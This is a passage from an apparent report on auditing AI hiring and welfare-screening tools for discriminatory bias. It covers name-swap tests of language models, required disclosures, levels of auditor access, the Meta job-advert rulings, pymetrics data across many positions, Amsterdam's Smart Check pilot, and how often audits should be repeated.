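Names can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant racial gap (b = 871, c = 904), but in those 1,775 pairs, 7% of the total, only one of two identically qualified candidates got an interview. Some of these differences may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Auditors can measure this randomness by submitting some applications twice, unchanged.

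#### How the test design affects the result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 profiles each for hiring, lending and triage, varied the name on them among 40 names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race they measured. When the candidates were identical except for a name, the models always returned a tie. When asked openly what the request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. Comparing identical CVs side by side may therefore reveal little about how a model ranks real applicants.

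Simple tests can also miss bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with tests in which models showed little bias when told not to discriminate. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates. The gaps all favoured Black and female candidates, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias.

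The bias a test finds can also depend on which output it examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of these models, GPT-4o-mini, favoured women for interviews in Gao and colleagues' test.

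The two designs differ because Keita and colleagues also changed the descriptive wording, for instance calling women "empathetic" and men "decisive". When they kept the wording the same, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from the adjectives.

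The way a test signals a user's race can change its conclusion about bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal and salary advice, signalling the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or a plain statement. The kind of signal affected the answers more than the race it stood for, and in some cases one signal suggested a bias in favour of Black users while another suggested a bias against them.

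These studies do not support a general claim that language models discriminate against women or Black applicants, or that they have stopped doing so. So an auditor has to test the vendor's tool with its real prompt, job descriptions and type of output, and should use more than one signal.

### What the audit report must disclose

Tomar proposes a standard of nine disclosures for fairness audits. They cover what the auditor compared, how much the result would vary anyway, and which groups bear the cost. The standard is for audits that choose between methods of reducing bias, but most of it carries over to an audit of a finished tool. Combined with the problems above, it suggests this minimum:

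| What to disclose | What it lets readers check |
|---|---|
| The main measure, the reason for it, and when the auditor chose it | whether the auditor picked a flattering measure afterwards |
| Applicants and selections in every group, including people of unknown race or sex | the ratios themselves |
| Confidence intervals and the number of comparisons | whether a gap could be chance |
| The employer's real cut-off, and ratios at other plausible ones | whether the result depends on where the auditor measured |
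| Results for combined groups, and the rule for leaving any out | whether averages conceal a badly treated group |
| For paired tests, the signals, prompt, model version, output and order of candidates | whether the test resembles real use |
| How much the results change when the auditor repeats the test | how much of a difference is noise |
| The smallest gap the test could reliably detect | how much a finding of "no bias" is worth |

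Few audits include the last two, though repeating a test takes little work. Tomar reran the same audit with complete data, changing only the random settings and the sampled records. In the cases used for comparison, the worst-served combination of race and sex changed 58% of the time. An auditor who ran the test only once might easily have named the wrong group as the worst treated.

An auditor can find the smallest gap a test can detect by planting a bias of known size in the data and checking whether the test recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. A careful auditor would therefore report an upper limit on a tool's bias rather than call the tool free of bias. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed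 by 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that reached half a point at most. The auditor could report that, for those five models and that prompt, names alone changed the average shortlisting rate by no more than about half a point.

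## How much access to the algorithm does an auditor need?

The access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find out. Records of real decisions can show that a hiring tool shortlists one group less often than another, but they seldom explain why. But the company usually decides what the auditor sees. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that companies have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires more, because an audit could expose poor performance, harm their reputation and perhaps make them liable.

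### Five levels of access

The tool in the earlier example shortlisted 60 of 200 white applicants and 21 of 100 Black applicants. Suppose it scores each CV from 0 to 100, and the employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 60.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use only | Do employers that use the tool reply less often to applicants with typically Black names? | Did the tool or a recruiter turn them down? |
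| Unlimited queries | Does changing the name on a CV change the tool's decision? | How did real applicants fare? |
| Scores and logs | How did the tool treat each group of real applicants? | What caused the gap? |
| Model internals | Which information in a CV lowers the score? | Why did the vendor design the tool this way? |
| Documents and staff | What did the vendor mean to measure, and what did it know about the gap? | Does the finished tool behave as the documents describe? |

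An auditor limited to public use of a hiring tool has no more access than a job seeker. The auditor can still send employers matched applications, but each one takes time, and a recruiter may have overruled the tool.

An auditor with unlimited queries can submit invented CVs straight to the tool, thousands if necessary, and see which ones it shortlists without involving a recruiter. This makes paired tests cheap, but the auditor can miss a penalty if the tool returns only a yes or no. If a typically Black name lowers a CV's score from 75 to 70, both versions pass when the cut-off is 70 or below, and the auditor sees no difference. An employer with a cut-off of 72 would reject the version with the typically Black name.

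Scores would reveal that penalty, and logs would show whether it affected anyone, because they record who applied, what score each person received and what the recruiter then did. Queries can't replace logs, because queries show how the tool responds to a CV but not which CVs people send. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that, for AI agents, even privileged access does not establish what happened if the provider or host could have altered the records. The same applies to a hiring tool's logs. The auditor can check them by running a sample of the logged CVs through the same version of the tool and comparing the scores.

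Model internals are the weights, which are numbers the tool learned in training, and the values it computes as it processes each CV. Casper and colleagues explain how an auditor could check whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics by training a classifier to predict from such computed values whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of sample conversations. An auditor of the hiring tool could try to predict applicants' race in the same way. If no capable classifier did better than chance, the scores could hardly differ by race. As with proxies in the training data, a successful prediction would not show that the tool uses the information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

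An auditor can learn from documents and staff what a company intended and knew. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives an example from Facebook's news feed. Around 2017, the company gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when it ranked posts. Its own data scientists found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking rules might have questioned the weighting years earlier. For the hiring tool, such access could show that the vendor had noticed the gap between white and Black applicants and sold the tool anyway.

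The levels of access are not cumulative. An auditor who has all of a model's weights but no logs cannot calculate an impact ratio for real applicants. Casper and colleagues therefore treat access to documents, data and code ("outside-the-box") as separate from query access ("black-box") and full access to the internals ("white-box").

### Are queries enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A tool that considered just 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant would have more than a million possible inputs, and one that reads free-text CVs has vastly more. The auditor has to guess which CVs are worth trying, and those guesses affect the result. A company that knows the test cases can also correct the tool's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.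 More generally, a system may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

An auditor who can only query the system will also struggle to find the cause of a problem. Suppose the hiring tool has a filter that discards CVs with unusual layouts before it scores the rest. The auditor would see the rejections but might not learn that the filter caused them, and so could not tell the vendor what to fix. Asking the tool to explain its decisions would not help much. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that the explanations language models generate for their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

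The reply to this argument is that disparate impact concerns outcomes, which an auditor can measure without opening the model. Cen and Alur apply this reasoning to New York's Local Law 144, whose audits consist of rates that an auditor can estimate by sampling. They therefore doubt that these audits need more than query access, provided the auditor knows what the applicant pool looks like. That condition is hard to meet, because the auditor needs a realistic set of CVs labelled with each person's race and sex.

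Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different kinds of fault in mind. Many of the failures that Casper and colleagues discuss are rare, such as hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, whereas disparate impact is measured by averaging over many people. If an auditor runs the tool on 10,000 representative CVs and it shortlists about 30% of them, the auditor can estimate the true rate to within about one percentage point. But if a fault affects one CV in 100,000, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of seeing it in that sample.

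Queries or logs are enough to measure a gap between large groups if the data on applicants are good. Explaining the gap takes more access. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal whether developers followed good practice or what they intended, which matters in much of American law. They still think auditors often don't need full access to everything involved in building a system.

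Companies have used the argument for query access to resist giving auditors any other kind. According to Casper and colleagues, when Google lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. That is reasonable for impact ratios, which nobody can calculate from source code, but it is a poor reason to withhold the code from an auditor who has found a gap and needs to explain it.

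### How access limits the conclusion

Cen and Alur distinguish evidence about how a company built a system from evidence about the system itself. Two vendors could train on the same CVs and end up with tools that treat groups differently, because they chose different settings or model types. An auditor who has seen only the training data can therefore report that it contains few Black applicants, but cannot conclude that the tool disadvantages them. To reach a firm conclusion about how that tool behaves, the auditor needs access to the trained model, even if only to query it.

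The conclusion also depends on who has to prove what. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of whether a system breaks a set limit. For a limit on the gap between two groups' selection rates, the quantity to test is:

g = |r₁ − r₂| − η

Here r₁ and r₂ are the selection rates and η is the largest gap allowed. The tool complies if g is zero or less. Suppose a regulator allowed a gap of five percentage points. The hiring tool's rates were 30% and 21%, so the observed g is four points. But with only 300 applicants, g would have to be about 8.6 points before the auditor could rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The verdict then depends on the starting assumption:

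| Starting assumption | What someone must show | Verdict on the same 300 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The tool complies | the gap is above five points by more than chance would explain | not shown, so the tool passes |
| The tool does not comply | the gap is below five points by more than chance would explain | not shown, so the tool fails |

Under the first assumption, the vendor benefits from giving the auditor little data. If the rates stayed the same, about 1,400 applicants would be enough to show a breach. Under the second, a vendor whose tool is fair has reason to hand over as much data as it can.

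New York's rules require audits to be statistically significant but do not specify what the auditor should initially assume about whether a tool complies. Cen and Alur point out that this makes the requirement ambiguous. If the auditor starts by assuming that a tool complies, and it does, no amount of data will produce a statistically significant confirmation.

### Facebook's job adverts: an audit from outside

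Without help from Facebook's owner, Meta, the campaign group Global Witness tested how Facebook distributes job adverts. It posted adverts for real jobs and let Facebook's system decide who saw them. It then checked the share of men and women among the viewers in Ads Manager, Meta's software for advertisers.

In the UK, Global Witness found that 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics were men, as were 75% of those who saw one for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw an advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw one for psychologists. Later tests covered France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa. Across all six countries, men were 90.9% of the viewers of mechanic adverts and women were 78.6% of the viewers of preschool teacher adverts, according to the group's 2023 press release, as reprinted by the British news site Ekklesia. In the Netherlands, 97%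 of those who saw an advert for a receptionist were women.

The pattern varied by country. Duffy and Dotto (2023) reported for CNN, in *EU: CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta*, that women were only 39% of viewers of an ad for a psychologist job in India, and that the audience for a pilot job ad in South Africa was fairly balanced. Global Witness could not analyse its results from Indonesia properly because Ads Manager did not identify the sex of many viewers.

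The share of an advert's viewers who are women depends partly on how many men and women use Facebook, so it is not a selection rate. The UK gaps are far too large to be explained by the mix of users. Global Witness put women at over 40% of users. If the figure was exactly 40%, and men and women used Facebook equally during the test, women saw the mechanic advert at about 0.06 times the rate for men and the pilot advert at 0.5 times. With a higher share of women, both ratios would be lower.

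The tests could not show why this happened. Facebook's system might have used people's sex directly, or their past clicks, or interests that differ between men and women. Other advertisers may also have paid more to reach women, so the cheaper slots mostly reached men. Meta did not answer CNN's questions about how it trains the algorithm. Global Witness also could not tell how many of the people who missed an advert were qualified for the job, and its figures on viewers came from Meta.

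On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights nevertheless ruled that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch users. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, the Institute accepted the tests as enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract it. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta acknowledged during the case that data on users' sex can be part of the algorithm, something that counting viewers could not have established.

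France's equality body, the Defender of Rights, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that the body found that the system treats users differently by sex and that this is indirect discrimination. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, the Defender of Rights recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed with the decision and was assessing its options.

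The Dutch ruling shows how the law can make up for poor access. Once outsiders had shown a large enough gap, Meta, which unlike them could examine the algorithm, had to justify or disprove the gap. This is the second starting assumption in the table above, except that the complainants had to present evidence before it applied.

The same approach would be harder to use on a CV-screening tool. Ads Manager gives any advertiser a breakdown of viewers by sex, but a rejected applicant receives no comparable information about the other candidates.

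### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Vendors worry that an auditor could leak their trade secrets or applicants' personal data, or make the system easier to attack. These concerns are weakest for selection rates, since a count of applicants by group reveals almost nothing about how a tool works. They are stronger for the training procedure, which Cen and Alur describe as arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system.

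Laws handle this conflict in different ways. Cen and Alur quote California's consumer privacy law, which requires some companies to assess the risks of their data processing but does not make them "divulge trade secrets". The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, and requires auditors to keep what they learn confidential. The European approach is better for auditing because it limits what auditors can disclose rather than what they can examine.

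Casper and colleagues describe several ways to give auditors deep access without letting the model leave the company's computers:

- **Secure rooms.** Auditors work at the company's premises with full access to the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person in much the same way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Sending people costs more than remote access but gives them more freedom to follow up what they find.
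- **Remote analysis.** Auditors run their own analyses on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying it. In one version, they develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Some seemingly harmless outputs could allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights, so someone has to settle disputes over particular requests.
- **Confidentiality terms.** Contracts specify what auditors must keep secret, as they do in financial auditing, where the law also restricts conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

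Mock data would also protect applicants' privacy. Confidentiality terms should cover the model and the personal data, but should not let the company suppress the selection rates or the auditor's conclusions. Casper and colleagues also want audits to disclose what access the auditor had, since readers cannot interpret the results without it.

Researchers who work without the company's agreement have no contract to rely on, so they need legal protection. The Digital Services Act gives some researchers access to platforms' data. Cen and Alur note that this lets them look for problems that regulators may not consider. The access rules cover Facebook, but not the vendor of an ordinary CV-screening tool. In the United States, a federal court concluded in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers who planned to test hiring websites with fake profiles would not commit a federal hacking crime merely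 by breaking the sites' terms of service. A website can still close the fake accounts, which would end the test.

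## What must be checked where the system is used?

An auditor with full access to a hiring tool's code would still not know how an employer uses the tool. The employer decides which jobs to use it for and what score is good enough, and its recruiters decide how far to trust the result. The mix of applicants also varies between employers. Any of these differences can cause a tool that treats groups alike in one workplace to disadvantage a group in another.

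### One tool in two workplaces

Suppose a vendor's tool gives these scores to the same numbers of men and women at each of two employers:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | 200 | 120 |
| 60 to 79 | 300 | 300 |
| Below 60 | 500 | 580 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A warehouse that interviews everyone who scores at least 60 selects 50% of the men and 42% of the women. The impact ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. A bank that requires a score of 80 selects 20% of the men and 12% of the women, for a ratio of 0.60. The gap is eight percentage points in both cases, but it lowers the ratio more when fewer people are selected. An employer could go from passing to failing the rule by raising its cut-off in a year with many applicants.

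The mix of applicants can change the ratio even if the cut-off stays the same. For example, a tool might select 60% of people with a forklift certificate and 30% of those without one, regardless of sex. If half the men and half the women who apply have the certificate, the tool selects both at the same rate and the ratio is 1. At an employer where 80% of the men but only 20% of the women have it, the tool selects 54% of men and 36% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.67. Whether this gap is justified depends on whether the job involves driving a forklift.

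Recruiters can then widen or narrow the gap. If a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, and recruiters turn down 10% of the recommended men but 30% of the recommended women, 270 men and 210 women get interviews. The ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 1 for the tool's recommendations but 0.78 after the recruiters' decisions.

Research on human oversight has produced mixed results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the gender fairness of shortlists made in different ways, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, recruiters choosing from those recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters searching by hand scored 0.813. The fairest shortlists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then also searched by hand. But other research has found that people who use algorithmic recommendations discriminate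 more than people without them, so an auditor has to measure the effect of oversight at each employer.

### Four million applications through one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) showed how much can change from one job to the next. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, obtained records from pymetrics, the vendor that had earlier paid for an audit of its code. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could have confidential information removed from the paper but could not veto its findings.

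Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, following the company's practice.

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is therefore about 0.90, and an auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to these totals would have found no problem. The results for individual positions were much worse:

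| Group | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Women | 17 (1.8%) | 0.6% |
| Men | 1 (0.1%) | 0.02% |

This test was fairly strict, since a position counted only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was still statistically significant after correcting for the many positions tested. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises to 17.6%.

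The gaps in these positions were large. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected racial group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have succeeded, an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points. Almost 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women. That figure is higher partly because they were compared with the most selected of a larger number of groups.

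Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that opposite gaps, for instance in warehouse and finance jobs, can cancel out in pooled figures. The published counts show adverse impact on white applicants in only four positions, which suggests that cancellation mattered less than dilution by the many positions with small gaps. Even grouping the positions by occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

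Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before clients use it, and the audit it paid for confirmed that it did so for the seven models inspected. A plausible explanation for the later gaps is that the people who applied for a given job differed from the people pymetrics had tested the model on.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position, whereas New York City's example of a vendor's audit appears to merge all employers' data. Bana advises employers to require rates by position in their vendor contracts. Many positions will have too few applicants for a reliable ratio. In such cases, the federal guidelines, quoted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), accept evidence from a longer period, or from the same procedure "used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere". An auditor could therefore combine data from several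 small finance teams that use the same model and cut-off, but should not add data from a warehouse just to enlarge the sample.

The study has limits. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Some employers saw three or five grades instead of a yes or no, and the researchers did not know how hiring managers used them. Games may also produce different patterns from CV screening.

### Rejection by the same vendor everywhere

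People who apply to several employers may not get the separate judgements they expect. Pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one company. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected every time, but that is only about 21 of 522 people, whereas the figure for four applications is based on more than 35,000.

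For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected by every employer was close to what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is limited because the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Weak candidates would receive more rejections even from employers that decided independently. The researchers had no measure of how good the real applicants were, so they could not separate the effect of ability from the effect of anything the employers shared.

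They also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But most people can't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to jobs linked to their own through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. If every firm ranks people the same way, the first firm hires the top candidate and the runner-up is then first in line at the next. This is a good argument when firms fill vacancies from a ranking, but it does not help people who fall below a fixed cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.5, a candidate who scores 0.4 is still rejected after better candidates have found jobs.

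An audit of a single employer cannot detect this problem. The vendor has the necessary records, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain them. Even then, discrimination law might offer no remedy, because the people every model rejects may not belong to a protected group.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam is one of the few deployers to have measured a system's bias both before and during live use. Its Smart Check model predicted which welfare applications deserved investigation for possible errors or fraud. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, analysed the model using totals that the city calculated for them. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, none of them sex, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

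The city had trained the system on past investigations, and more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", though caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city also admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

Whether the original model looked biased against people without Dutch nationality depended on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
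|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged by the model, because an unnecessary investigation can be distressing. Investigators may demand bank statements and visit people's homes. This measure is also practical because the city could calculate it by following up only the people the model flagged.

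In the first test, experts rechecked flagged applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people of non-Western nationality as those of Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its own caseworkers, who were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women, according to an investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center.

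To correct the model, the city reweighted the training examples. Among applications labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people of Western nationality and less to those of non-Western nationality. It did the opposite for the other applications. The gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and everyone else. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

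The city then ran a live pilot from June to August 2023, covering nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The model also increased the number of investigations, although the city had meant it to reduce them, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

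The excess investigations are fairly easy to explain. The training data contained so many suspicious cases that the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, a relative difference of 22%, z would be about 1.8, just short of statistical significance. The city also could not compare the model with caseworkers over the same period, because the model had replaced their initial screening.

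The project team wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It returned to its manual process, which its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Measuring the bias protected applicants from a flawed model, but the city had not yet fixed the process the model was meant to improve.

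### What to inspect on site

On paper, Smart Check had careful human oversight. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry describes one employee who checks whether a flagged application needs investigating, another who investigates it, and a third who decides. Staff also received training and written instructions on not trusting the model too much. An on-site auditor has to check whether staff follow such procedures.

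The logs should include scores, decisions, the software version and the cut-off in force that day. Changes to the cut-off need their own record, with the reason and the name of the person responsible. The auditor should also sit with staff and look at their screens, because a red label or a ranking can influence staff more than the underlying number. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* gives the example of a tool that shows candidates over several pages, where recruiters mostly contact people on the first page. An audit that counted everyone on the list as selected would miss this.

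The auditor should compare across groups how often staff override the tool by rejecting people it recommended, and how often they do so by accepting people it did not. A very low override rate may mean that the tool is good or that nobody is checking its recommendations. The time staff spend on each case can help show which is true, as can their responses to a few deliberately wrong recommendations in a training exercise.

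**Complaints and appeals** need a similar comparison. The auditor should ask who complains, how long a reply takes, how often the decision changes, and whether the reviewer can see the original score. The auditor can also file a test complaint, much as the New York State Comptroller's staff made test calls, to see whether it reaches the right person.

Selection rates rarely reveal problems with **access for disabled people**. Someone who cannot finish a timed game may never receive a score, and some analyses exclude unscored applications, as Bommasani and colleagues did. An auditor should count the people who start but do not finish, try the tool with a screen reader and without a mouse, and request an alternative assessment to check whether it arrives in time. The testers should include disabled people, who will notice barriers that others miss.

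Finally, the auditor should ask **who is responsible** for bias in the system, and whether that person can change the cut-off or switch the system off. At many employers, the vendor and the customer may each assume that the other is watching the results.

### Criterion audits

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by Khoa Lam and colleagues, describes how to combine these checks with the statistics. In a "criterion audit", an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of requirements drawn from a law or standard. For New York's Local Law 144, the list has 14 criteria. Eight concern the disparate impact analysis, including which data the company used and what it counted as a positive outcome. Three governance criteria require the company to have someone accountable for the risk of disparate impact, define that person's duties, and prove that the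 person has carried them out. The last three require a risk assessment that identifies and evaluates the ways the tool could cause bias.

The auditor first learns how the system works, then reviews documents the company submits. To verify them, the auditor might interview staff, check official messages, or watch someone repeat a calculation. The auditor then reports publicly whether the company met each criterion. Findings from one part of the audit should also inform the others. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters look only at the first page of candidates, the auditor of the statistics should check that the selection rate accounts for this.

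This method examines much more than Local Law 144 requires, but the company runs the bias tests and the auditor checks them. Lam and colleagues argue that auditors are more impartial when they do not judge their own testing, but acknowledge that testing by the auditor may better prevent rubber-stamping. They have a commercial interest, since they all work for BABL AI, which sells these audits.

The 14 main criteria do not mention separate results for each position, so a company could meet them with the kind of pooled data that hid the gaps at pymetrics. Good governance is not enough either. Amsterdam had assigned duties, completed several impact assessments and corrected the bias it found, so it would probably have satisfied a criterion audit just before the pilot. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who opposed the project, said the city had "used all the tools in the responsible-AI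 tool kit". Even so, the city discovered the new bias only from the live results.

### Community members as auditors

People outside the organisation may notice harms that its experts overlook. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) recruited 110 people online to assess descriptions of 13 public-sector AI systems. Participants first watched a short video on AI bias and saw a worked example by a fictional social worker. Each then assessed up to three systems, rating the risk of a mistake and naming the groups each system might harm.

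They distinguished serious risks from minor ones reasonably well. On a five-point scale, they rated a system for detecting immigration fraud 4.33 and one for optimising renewable energy 3.20. In 81.5% of responses, they named at least one group that the researchers had listed as at risk, but on average they found only 51.6% of the listed groups. They recognised race and national origin in more than 86% of the cases where the researchers considered them relevant. The figure was 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for parental status.

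Jackson and colleagues also report a gap between noticing a harm and wanting developers to act on it. For instance, participants named parents as at risk more often than they made parents a priority. The evidence is thin, because chance could easily produce all the differences they report for individual groups. The researchers also wrote the list of correct answers themselves, and the participants read about systems that did not affect them.

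People who are subject to a system can also influence its design and question whether it should be used at all. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, and in response cut the number of variables and left out age. The council still wanted the experiment stopped, arguing that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Comparing error rates between groups cannot resolve that objection, so an auditor should report it alongside the measurements.

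Neither its bias tests nor the council's feedback led the city to check how Smart Check treated parents. Parents were also the group that participants in Jackson and colleagues' study missed most often. The researchers suggest giving community auditors a checklist of groups that a system might affect. Professional auditors could use the same checklist when deciding which groups to compare.

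## How often should a high-risk system be audited?

A bias audit can go out of date as the system's inputs, the people it judges or its behaviour change over time, which is called drift. A regulator can require a new audit at a fixed interval or after every material change. It can also require the company to monitor the system continuously and have an outsider review the results periodically. Each approach catches problems that the others miss, and the evidence supports combining them.

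### Intervals in current rules

| Rule | Regular interval | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | a bias audit no more than one year old | no requirement specified |
| EU AI Act, system with a notified body's certificate | certificate lasts up to four years for Annex III systems, five for AI in regulated products | new assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| EU AI Act, system that the provider assesses itself | none, but the provider must monitor the system throughout its life | the provider repeats its own assessment after a "substantial modification" |
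| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines | independent audit at least once a year | new risk assessment before launching critical features |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for managing AI | three-year certificate, with a check at least once a year | the company reports significant changes, and the certifier may make an extra visit |

The AI Act's certificates will matter little for hiring tools, which do not need a notified body's assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose, so a vendor that planned regular retraining from the start might never have to repeat the assessment. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) points out that the Act's monitoring duty does not specify what should trigger a review either.

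Colorado, Illinois, New Jersey and California do not require outside bias audits of hiring tools, so they set no interval for them. Colorado's 2024 act would have required an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, but it never took effect. Some American court settlements are stricter. Liu cites a 2022 settlement that had Meta report to an independent reviewer every four months against numerical targets, and a 2024 settlement that requires SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, to have a third party validate any new score before using it.

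### What a yearly audit misses

A fixed interval is easy to enforce. An inspector only has to check the date of the last audit, and the company cannot avoid a new one by denying that anything has changed. The company can also plan the work and the cost.

The main drawback of yearly audits is delay. If a fault is equally likely to appear at any moment between audits, it goes undetected for six months on average. In that time, an employer with 100 applicants a month from the affected group would judge about 600 of them with a faulty tool.

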